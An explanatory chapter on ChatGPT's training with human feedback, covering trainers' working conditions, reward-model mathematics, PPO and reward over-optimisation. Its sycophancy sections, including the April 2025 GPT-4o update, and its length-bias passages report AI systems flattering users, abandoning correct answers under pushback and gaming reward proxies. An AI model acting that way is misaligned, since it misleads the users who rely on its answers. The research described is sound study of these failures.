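Far more people seem to have worked on ChatGPT than on InstructGPT. According to The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*, OpenAI hired hundreds of people in the months before the release to use an early version. They showed it how to respond to particular questions, rated its responses and corrected its mistakes. A larger team makes the data less dependent on any one person's taste but is harder to supervise. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with the trainers, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI has not published a survey of ChatGPT's trainers or a figure for how often they agreed.

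The Times describes the workers who prepare data for the industry as low-paid. People often confuse ChatGPT's trainers with workers in Kenya who did a different job. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to the outsourcing company Sama, starting in November 2021. Around three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such content, which later became part of ChatGPT, and to help remove toxic text from training data.

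Sama workers decided whether passages belonged to a forbidden category. They did not compare a chatbot's answers, and Perrigo does not report that OpenAI used their labels to train a reward model. They are also unlikely to have ranked anything for ChatGPT, because Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, when GPT-3.5 had only just finished training.

Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to payslips and other documents Perrigo reviewed, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Three employees said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

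All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear, and the document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

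### Whose preferences a ranking contains

A few dozen or even a few hundred contractors do not represent the people who use a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues made this criticism of InstructGPT themselves, and thought the trainers were only part of the problem. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the borderline cases, so the data reflected their preferences too. Customers determined which requests the trainers saw, and a customer's interests can conflict with those of its own users. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible. The customers were also unrepresentative, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees and so favoured people in the employees' networks.

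The researchers replied that they had set out to show that a model can be aligned to a specific group of people for a specific application. They did not claim that they, their contractors or their customers were the right source of preferences. They added that no training process can satisfy everyone, and suggested that developers might build models that adapt to different groups' preferences. They also thought that one group's judgement should sometimes count for more, such as when a text disproportionately affects a minority.

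This defence is reasonable for a research project but less convincing for ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered to the general public for almost any purpose.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of individual trainers mattered little for InstructGPT. Trainers who had produced none of its training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as those who had. The researchers also divided their trainers into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the trainers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, so the models had mostly learned preferences the trainers shared. But everyone in these tests came from the same vendors and worked for the same researchers, so the results show that one contractor's judgement is a good substitute for another's but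 are little evidence of what users would prefer.

How often trainers and users agree probably depends a lot on the subject of the request. They would mostly agree that an answer insisting on dissolving instant yeast is worse than one that admits the mistake. They are more likely to disagree about how long or friendly an answer should be, or about politics and morals. Of the InstructGPT training prompts whose answers trainers ranked, about 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. That 1.1% is around 365 prompts, or about nine per trainer, which is very little to base a model's way of answering moral questions on.

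A single ranking cannot suit all users, even when they disagree only about style. An experienced baker may want one line about the temperature, while a beginner wants an explanation. A trainer who can't tell from the conversation which of them is asking has to choose, and the chatbot learns to give both the same kind of answer.

### Rating real conversations in 2026

OpenAI now has hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). The contractors read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Internal documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026) described the reviews as still under way in November 2026.

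The contractors reportedly score conversations from one to seven, the same range that InstructGPT's trainers used before ranking. This detail comes from Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, so it is less certain than the rest. The written critiques are a more important change, because contractors can use them to explain why one answer is better than another, while a ranking records only which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that critiques or edits might be more efficient feedback than comparisons.

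Other companies' raters do similar work. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer on the platform Outlier who reviews real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT, usually in half-hour blocks. She scores each reply against a rubric. For a cover letter, for example, she checks that it covers the experience required in the job description, is grammatical and has the right tone. Most of her projects paid an average of $17 to $20 an hour. A rubric like this leaves less room for personal taste than a request to rank answers by quality, though someone still has to decide what it includes.

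Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented users but raises privacy concerns. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. According to Le Fil IA, the setting that permits these reviews is on by default. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, but the company pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Constantin argues that European law requires OpenAI to inform users from the moment it collects a conversation, whether or not a contractor could identify them.

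The contractors on Project Lily also have to work out what a stranger wanted by reading the conversation. ChatGPT's first trainers played the user themselves, so a trainer who played the baker knew what the baker wanted. The summary of the user's history may help the contractors, but it also reveals more about the user.

For some of the project's aims, it helps that the contractor is detached from the user's situation. A user who has just shown the chatbot a bad business plan may well prefer the reply that praises it, so asking users which reply they liked would reward flattery. OpenAI instead pays someone with no stake in the plan to give the flattering reply a low score. In such cases the contractor's judgement is supposed to differ from the user's, and OpenAI decides how it should differ.

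## The reward model: turning rankings into a score

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model produces in training, but trainers can rank only the answers they have read. Each of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning runs involved about 256,000 answers, roughly as many as the trainers had ranked for the whole project. OpenAI therefore trained another network to predict the trainers' judgments.

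### A language model with a single output

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and substituted one that converts the list into a single number:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

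Here $x$ is the prompt, or for ChatGPT the conversation so far, and $y$ is an answer to it. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the new layer. Engineers usually take $h$ at the last token of the answer, where the network has processed both the prompt and the full answer. Training adjusts the whole network, but it starts from a language model because 33,000 rankings are too few to teach a network English or facts about yeast.

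The InstructGPT paper gives two accounts of which language model the reward model started from. In the main text, it is the supervised model. In the appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly of questions and answers. OpenAI used this model largely for historical reasons, and the other starting points gave similar results.

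The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the model it scored had 175 billion. A larger one could reach a lower loss on held-out rankings, but its training was less stable. This instability mattered because OpenAI also used a copy of the reward model to make PPO's value function, a network that predicts the final score while an answer is still unfinished. Using 175 billion parameters for both would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the small reward model led to equally strong chat-ready models, so OpenAI used the same one for policies of every size. But a reward model 29 times smaller than the policy has probably learned fewer facts, which makes it a poor judge of whether an obscure claim is true.

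None of these details is known for ChatGPT. OpenAI referred to "these reward models" in the plural, probably because each iteration of the process had its own.

### From a preference to a loss

The training method relies on a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person will prefer one option to the other. If $y_w$ is the answer the trainer preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, then

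$$\log \frac{P(y_w \succ y_l)}{1 - P(y_w \succ y_l)} = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. As in pre-training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, in this case the trainer's choice: $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l))$.

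Take the four answers to the baker who objected to the advice about yeast. Suppose the trainer breaks the tie and ranks them A, B, D, C, and a partly trained reward model scores them 1.2, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9. The ranking contains six pairs:

| Pair (preferred answer first) | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 79% | 0.241 |
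| A and C | 2.1 | 89% | 0.116 |
| B and D | 0.8 | 69% | 0.371 |
| B and C | 1.6 | 83% | 0.184 |
| D and C | 0.8 | 69% | 0.371 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.293** |

A model that gave all four answers the same score would have a mean loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the trainer had ranked B above A, the loss on that pair would have been 0.974, and the mean would have risen to 0.376.

For each pair, training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.38 for A and B but only 0.11 for A and C, so most of the push comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

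Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, each answer has one score, so the log-odds of preferring one answer to another must add up. If they are 0.5 for A over B and 0.8 for B over D, they must be 1.3 for A over D. The scores therefore cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to D and D to A. They also don't show whether trainers disagree because some made mistakes or because their tastes differ.

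### Keeping the pairs from one prompt together

For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The fraction keeps a ranking of nine answers, with its 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

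The researchers found that the reward model overfitted when all the pairs were shuffled into one big dataset: it memorised particular answers and got worse at judging new ones. An answer from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and the model adjusted its parameters after each, so one pass through the data resembled eight. The researchers therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, which contributes to only one adjustment. This fixed the overfitting and saved computation, because the network had to process each answer once instead of once for every pair.

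Even then, the researchers could train the reward model for only one epoch, because further passes quickly made its predictions worse. The supervised models, by contrast, had improved in human ratings over sixteen epochs.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. To remove this ambiguity, the researchers shifted all the scores before reinforcement learning so that the trainers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration. But this comparison is rough, because trainers never compared answers to different prompts, so their rankings can't correct a reward model that scores every answer about baking one point too high.

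### Pairs or whole rankings

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as if they were independent, which they are not. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this shortcut with a model of the whole ranking, known as Plackett–Luce. It assumes that the trainer picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on:

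$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}$$

For the four scores above, this gives the trainer's order a probability of 21%. Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives only 17%, because independent comparisons can contradict each other, and some of the probability goes to combinations of results that no ranking can produce.

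Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows, which supports OpenAI's choice. With a lot of data, the whole-ranking method has a smaller error, and in their simulations its advantage was larger for nine answers than for four. OpenAI could therefore have learned somewhat more from the same rankings. The proof assumes that trainers choose in this way and that only the reward model's last layer is trained, whereas OpenAI trained the entire network.

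They also constructed a case with four answers in which picking the one with the highest estimated score remains a bad strategy however much data there is. The data hardly cover some answers, so their estimated scores can be far too high. This matters once PPO starts training the model to give high-scoring answers.

### How much there was to learn

InstructGPT's reward models predicted a trainer's choice about as well as another trainer would have. They were right 72.4% of the time for trainers whose rankings they had learned from and 69.6% for others, while trainers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

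Whether they could have done better depends on how the disagreements were distributed. Suppose trainers agreed completely on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. They would then agree 72.6% of the time overall, no predictor could beat that figure, and the reward models had learned practically everything there was to learn. If trainers were instead equally unsure about every pair, the earlier calculation applies, and a perfect predictor would be right 84% of the time. The real ceiling must lie somewhere between these two extremes. (This is only approximate, because the agreement figure has a margin of error of 1.5 points and the two measurements may not cover the same kinds of pairs.)

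Random disagreement among trainers does limited harm because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out over 33,000 prompts, but a preference that most trainers share does not, even if it is slight and has little to do with quality.

### Longer answers

OpenAI said at launch that trainers preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive". In the bread example, a trainer with this preference would rank the longer answer B above A. Instructions may not be enough to prevent this. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation listed avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful.

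OpenAI published no measurements of the effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured it in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public datasets. The first contains the human comparisons that OpenAI collected for WebGPT. In the second, votes on the technical forum Stack Exchange determine which answer is better. For the third, RLCD, a language model was told to write a good and a bad reply to each message, so nobody ranked them.

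| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
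| Wins against the supervised model, PPO rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after PPO within each band. On the WebGPT data, scores hardly rose among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the overall increase came from longer answers.

For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that peaks at a target length $L$:

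$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

The models trained this way won about as often as those trained with a real reward model. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favour long answers, but that could explain only part of the result. On the WebGPT data, the researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model. These were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

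The WebGPT trainers preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. To find out why, the researchers examined how the models learned. On most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal even after several epochs of training. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in many pairs where the trainers had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, so it can outweigh the other reasons for a preference when those are hard to detect.

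Balancing the comparisons by length worked well only on Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than the supervised model's and won 57% of the time against those from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Researchers have since tried many other corrections, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several of them. One method, ODIN, trains the reward model to give separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score before reinforcement learning. Averaging several reward models helps somewhat, but they often make the same errors.

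Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured verbose answers. The developers of several newer ones had curated the data to remove that preference, but these models penalised length so much that they could score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias shifts optimisation pressure elsewhere.

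### Agreement with the user

Trainers may also favour answers that agree with the user. In the bread conversation, the baker was right about instant yeast, so the answers that conceded the point deserved to rank above the one that insisted otherwise. But a trainer who knows nothing about yeast might rank them the same way even if the baker were wrong. A reward model trained on many such rankings can learn to give high scores to answers that give in. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

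Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including gpt-3.5-turbo (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). After an assistant answered a question, they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants sometimes dropped correct answers, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences could be responsible for sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A Bradley–Terry model whose score was a weighted sum of these features then predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the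 same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers against the reward model for Claude 2 made some forms of sycophancy more common and others less common. Sharma and colleagues also used the same reward model to score answers in conversations where the user explicitly asked for the truth, and selecting answers by those scores produced more truthful ones. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, but it normally gave truth too little weight.

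A small preference can have a large effect on the trained model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed mathematically. They start from an idealised version of reinforcement learning, in which each answer's probability grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x, y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $\eta$ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with probability $p$. If agreeing answers score $\Delta$ more than correcting ones on average, then weak optimisation raises the probability of agreement by approximately

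$$\eta \, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

If trainers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, it scores about 0.2 higher than the other answer. If nothing else affects the score and the original model agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 55% of the time with $\eta = 1$, the same rate as the trainers, and 88% of the time with $\eta = 10$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, so training should do the most harm on questions where the original model was unsure.

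They also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions on which the user held a false belief and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on 30% to 40% of them. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the other questions.

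Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since people who share the user's misconception will prefer to have it confirmed. The conjecture would apply to ChatGPT if the trainers who held the conversations also ranked the answers, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether they did. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief, and prove how large the penalty needs to be. But a developer would first need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement.

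Two papers from 2026 make the case against human preferences look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) questions a common test for sycophancy, which counts how often a model changes its answer under pressure. A model may change its answer because the user's claim affects it strongly, or because it only weakly favored its original answer. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly change how strongly the model favors its original answer, so part of the apparent increase in sycophancy may come from the test.

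### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how the wrong mix of rewards made ChatGPT sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

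OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more technical detail. By then, the company was combining many reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

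For example, suppose a user shares a poor business plan. Using invented numbers, say the primary signal scores honest criticism 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 2 points above criticism. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, criticism comes out ahead by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery comes out ahead by 0.2, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

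OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. A preference for flattery would have affected both the training signal and the user test, so the user test could not have revealed it.

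Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team and since left OpenAI, welcomed the explanation but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It did not explain what the primary signal was, so it is unclear whether rankings by paid trainers had been limiting the flattery.

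### Several graders instead of one

ChatGPT's original reward came from models trained on rankings. By 2025, OpenAI also considered whether answers were correct, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. Some of these signals can come from graders that are not trained on rankings.

A language model can judge answers against written rules. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the technical report, copies of GPT-4 read a request, an answer and a rubric, and OpenAI used their judgments to reward the chatbot for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing innocent ones. Such rules can cover cases that trainers rarely see in randomly chosen messages. A model can also compare answers in place of the trainers, and developers can then train an ordinary reward model on its choices.

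Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because explicit rules and AI judges need not inherit the biases of human raters. But rules and AI judges can have biases of their own. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the one with no human judgements favoured longer answers the most.

A program can check the answers to some tasks by running code against tests, comparing a number with the known solution, or verifying a formal proof. Flattery doesn't raise the score from a correct checker, and a developer can set the penalty for a wrong answer directly. But no program can check whether advice about cold dough is clear, tactful and the right length, so answers to much of what people ask a chatbot must be judged some other way.

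Using more graders also creates more places where an error can go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, the habit also spread to answers given without the personality.

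Some of the model's answers then became demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction about goblins to its coding agent's prompt.

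## Fine-tuning with PPO, and repeating the cycle

The reward model only scores answers, so OpenAI used PPO to train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often. Schulman and four colleagues had published PPO in 2017. OpenAI didn't disclose the PPO settings for ChatGPT, so InstructGPT's are the best available guide.

### One update

PPO repeats these steps:

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
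2. The reward model scores each complete answer.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the supervised model.
4. The value function estimates how much each token improved or worsened the expected result.
5. The program makes the tokens that helped more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one batch can move the policy.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for PPO, all from customers. The prompts needed no demonstrations or rankings, because the reward model scored the answers. The policy generated 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, or about eight answers per prompt. The value function had 6 billion parameters, like the reward model it started from.

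### The KL penalty

The supervised model stays frozen during PPO, and the training program compares the policy with it at every token. Over a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the net reward comes to

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two models.

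Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and the policy writes two answers to the baker. The first scores 1.5 and has a log-ratio of 20, so its net reward is $1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$. The second opens with effusive praise for the question and scores higher, at 1.8, but its log-ratio is 50, so its net reward is only $1.8 - 1.0 = 0.8$.

A log-ratio of 20 means that the policy is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the supervised model to write exactly this answer. In a 100-token answer, the policy reaches that ratio by giving each token a probability only 22% higher than the supervised model does.

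A penalty of this size is weaker than it looks. If training continued until the average net reward could rise no further, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}$$

Shapira and colleagues used this idealised training to study sycophancy, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.02$, $\eta$ is 50, so a score lead of only 0.2 over another answer would multiply an answer's odds against it by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In practice, developers stop PPO long before it reaches that point, so the number of updates probably limits how far the policy moves at least as much as the penalty does.

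### Which tokens get the credit

The reward model gives one score to an answer of perhaps a hundred tokens, most of which had little effect on the score. The value function helps assign credit to individual tokens by predicting, from the text so far, how much net reward is still to come.

Suppose the policy has written "Cold dough needs" and the value function predicts 0.6. The policy then adds "three", and the prediction rises to 1.1. The advantage of "three" is the increase of 0.5, ignoring the small penalty on the token. A word that leaves the prediction unchanged has an advantage of about zero.

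The usual formula also takes later tokens into account:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the prediction before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward for that token. For most tokens $r_t$ is just the KL penalty, but for the last one it also includes the reward model's score. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage of "three" depends only on how the prediction changed at that word, which is misleading if the value function is wrong. If $\lambda$ is 1, the later predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the total reward from "three" onwards minus the prediction before it. That relies less on the value function, but the word gets credit or blame for everything after it. Developers choose a value between 0 and 1.

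### The clip limit

Engineers usually split a batch into smaller parts and adjust the policy after each. By the later adjustments, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers, so the estimated advantages become less reliable. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far on the strength of one batch. It maximises

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

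where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and $\epsilon$ is the clip limit.

Say the probability of "three" was 0.20 at that time and has since risen to 0.27, a ratio of 1.35. With an advantage of 0.5, the unclipped product is $1.35 \times 0.5 = 0.675$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the clipped ratio is 1.2 and the product is 0.60. PPO uses the smaller product, 0.60, which doesn't change if the probability rises further. Once the probability passes 0.24, this token's term in the objective no longer pushes it up, although adjustments for other tokens can still raise it.

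Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If a token has an advantage of −0.5 but its ratio has risen to 1.35, the unclipped product is −0.675 and the clipped one is −0.60. PPO uses the lower value, −0.675, which depends on the token's probability, so training can still push that probability back down.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, while the KL penalty discourages moving away from the original supervised model. A policy can stay within the clip limit on every batch and still end up far from that original model.

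### Pre-training text in the mix

The first models that Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO had become worse than GPT-3 at some things nobody had asked them to give up. These included two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, a test of choosing sensible continuations called HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed in updates on ordinary pre-training text, so the full objective was

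$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The second term is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed, weighted by $\gamma$. It rewards the policy for continuing to predict web pages and other ordinary text well. The KL penalty cannot ensure this on its own, because it compares the two models only on answers to training prompts.

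The extra term greatly reduced the losses on these tests without lowering trainers' preference for the models' answers. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for models trained with the extra term, unless they specify otherwise. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used such a term to train ChatGPT.

These losses are measured against GPT-3, and InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning before PPO, so some of the damage may have come from that earlier step. The losses therefore don't necessarily conflict with the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning left unrelated abilities almost unchanged.

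### An episode that ends after one answer

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of a task from beginning to end, such as a game of chess. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in a bandit environment. In each episode, the policy receives a customer's prompt, writes one answer token by token, and receives a reward. The episode then ends, without a reply from the user.

For ChatGPT, the natural equivalent is to give the policy the conversation so far, have it write the next assistant message, score that message and stop. This is an inference from the way trainers ranked single messages and from OpenAI's statement that it used the same methods as for InstructGPT. If it is correct, the reward did not depend on how a conversation ended.

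With invented scores for replies to the baker's first question, general tips on flat bread score 0.9 and asking about the kitchen's temperature scores 0.6. The best next message would score 1.0 after the tips, but 1.6 after the baker has been asked and has mentioned the cold kitchen. Asking therefore has the higher total over two messages, 2.2 to 1.9, but training that ends the episode after one message favours the tips because it counts only the first score.

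Longer episodes would need someone to write the baker's reply. With hundreds of thousands of answers, only a simulated user could do that, and simulated users in 2022 would have been even less realistic than the ones researchers have tested since.

### Several iterations

The launch post doesn't describe an iteration, but the method suggests that trainers would hold new conversations with the improved chatbot and rank new sets of its answers. OpenAI would then train a new reward model on these rankings, perhaps together with the old ones, and run PPO again.

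Without new rankings, the reward model becomes less reliable as PPO changes the chatbot. It learned from an earlier version's answers, and the chatbot's new answers no longer resemble those. Suppose the supervised model's answers to the baker run from 50 to 200 words, and within this range the longer ones are more useful. A reward model can fit the rankings well by giving longer answers higher scores. PPO then trains the chatbot to write 600-word answers, which no trainer has seen, and the reward model scores them higher still. In the next round, trainers read the 600-word answers and rank some of them last, so the new reward model can learn where length stops helping.

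Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons for InstructGPT came from supervised models, and only some came from models trained with PPO. OpenAI said it performed "several iterations" for ChatGPT, which suggests that a larger share of ChatGPT's comparisons came from models trained with PPO.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is hard to study with real trainers, because researchers would have to pay people to judge answers from every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model to judge the answers instead. The paper came out a month before ChatGPT, and Schulman and Hilton worked on both.

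The stand-in was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which the researchers treated as the true standard and called the "gold" model. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for testing. They then ran PPO against a small reward model while tracking the gold score, which was not used in the PPO training.

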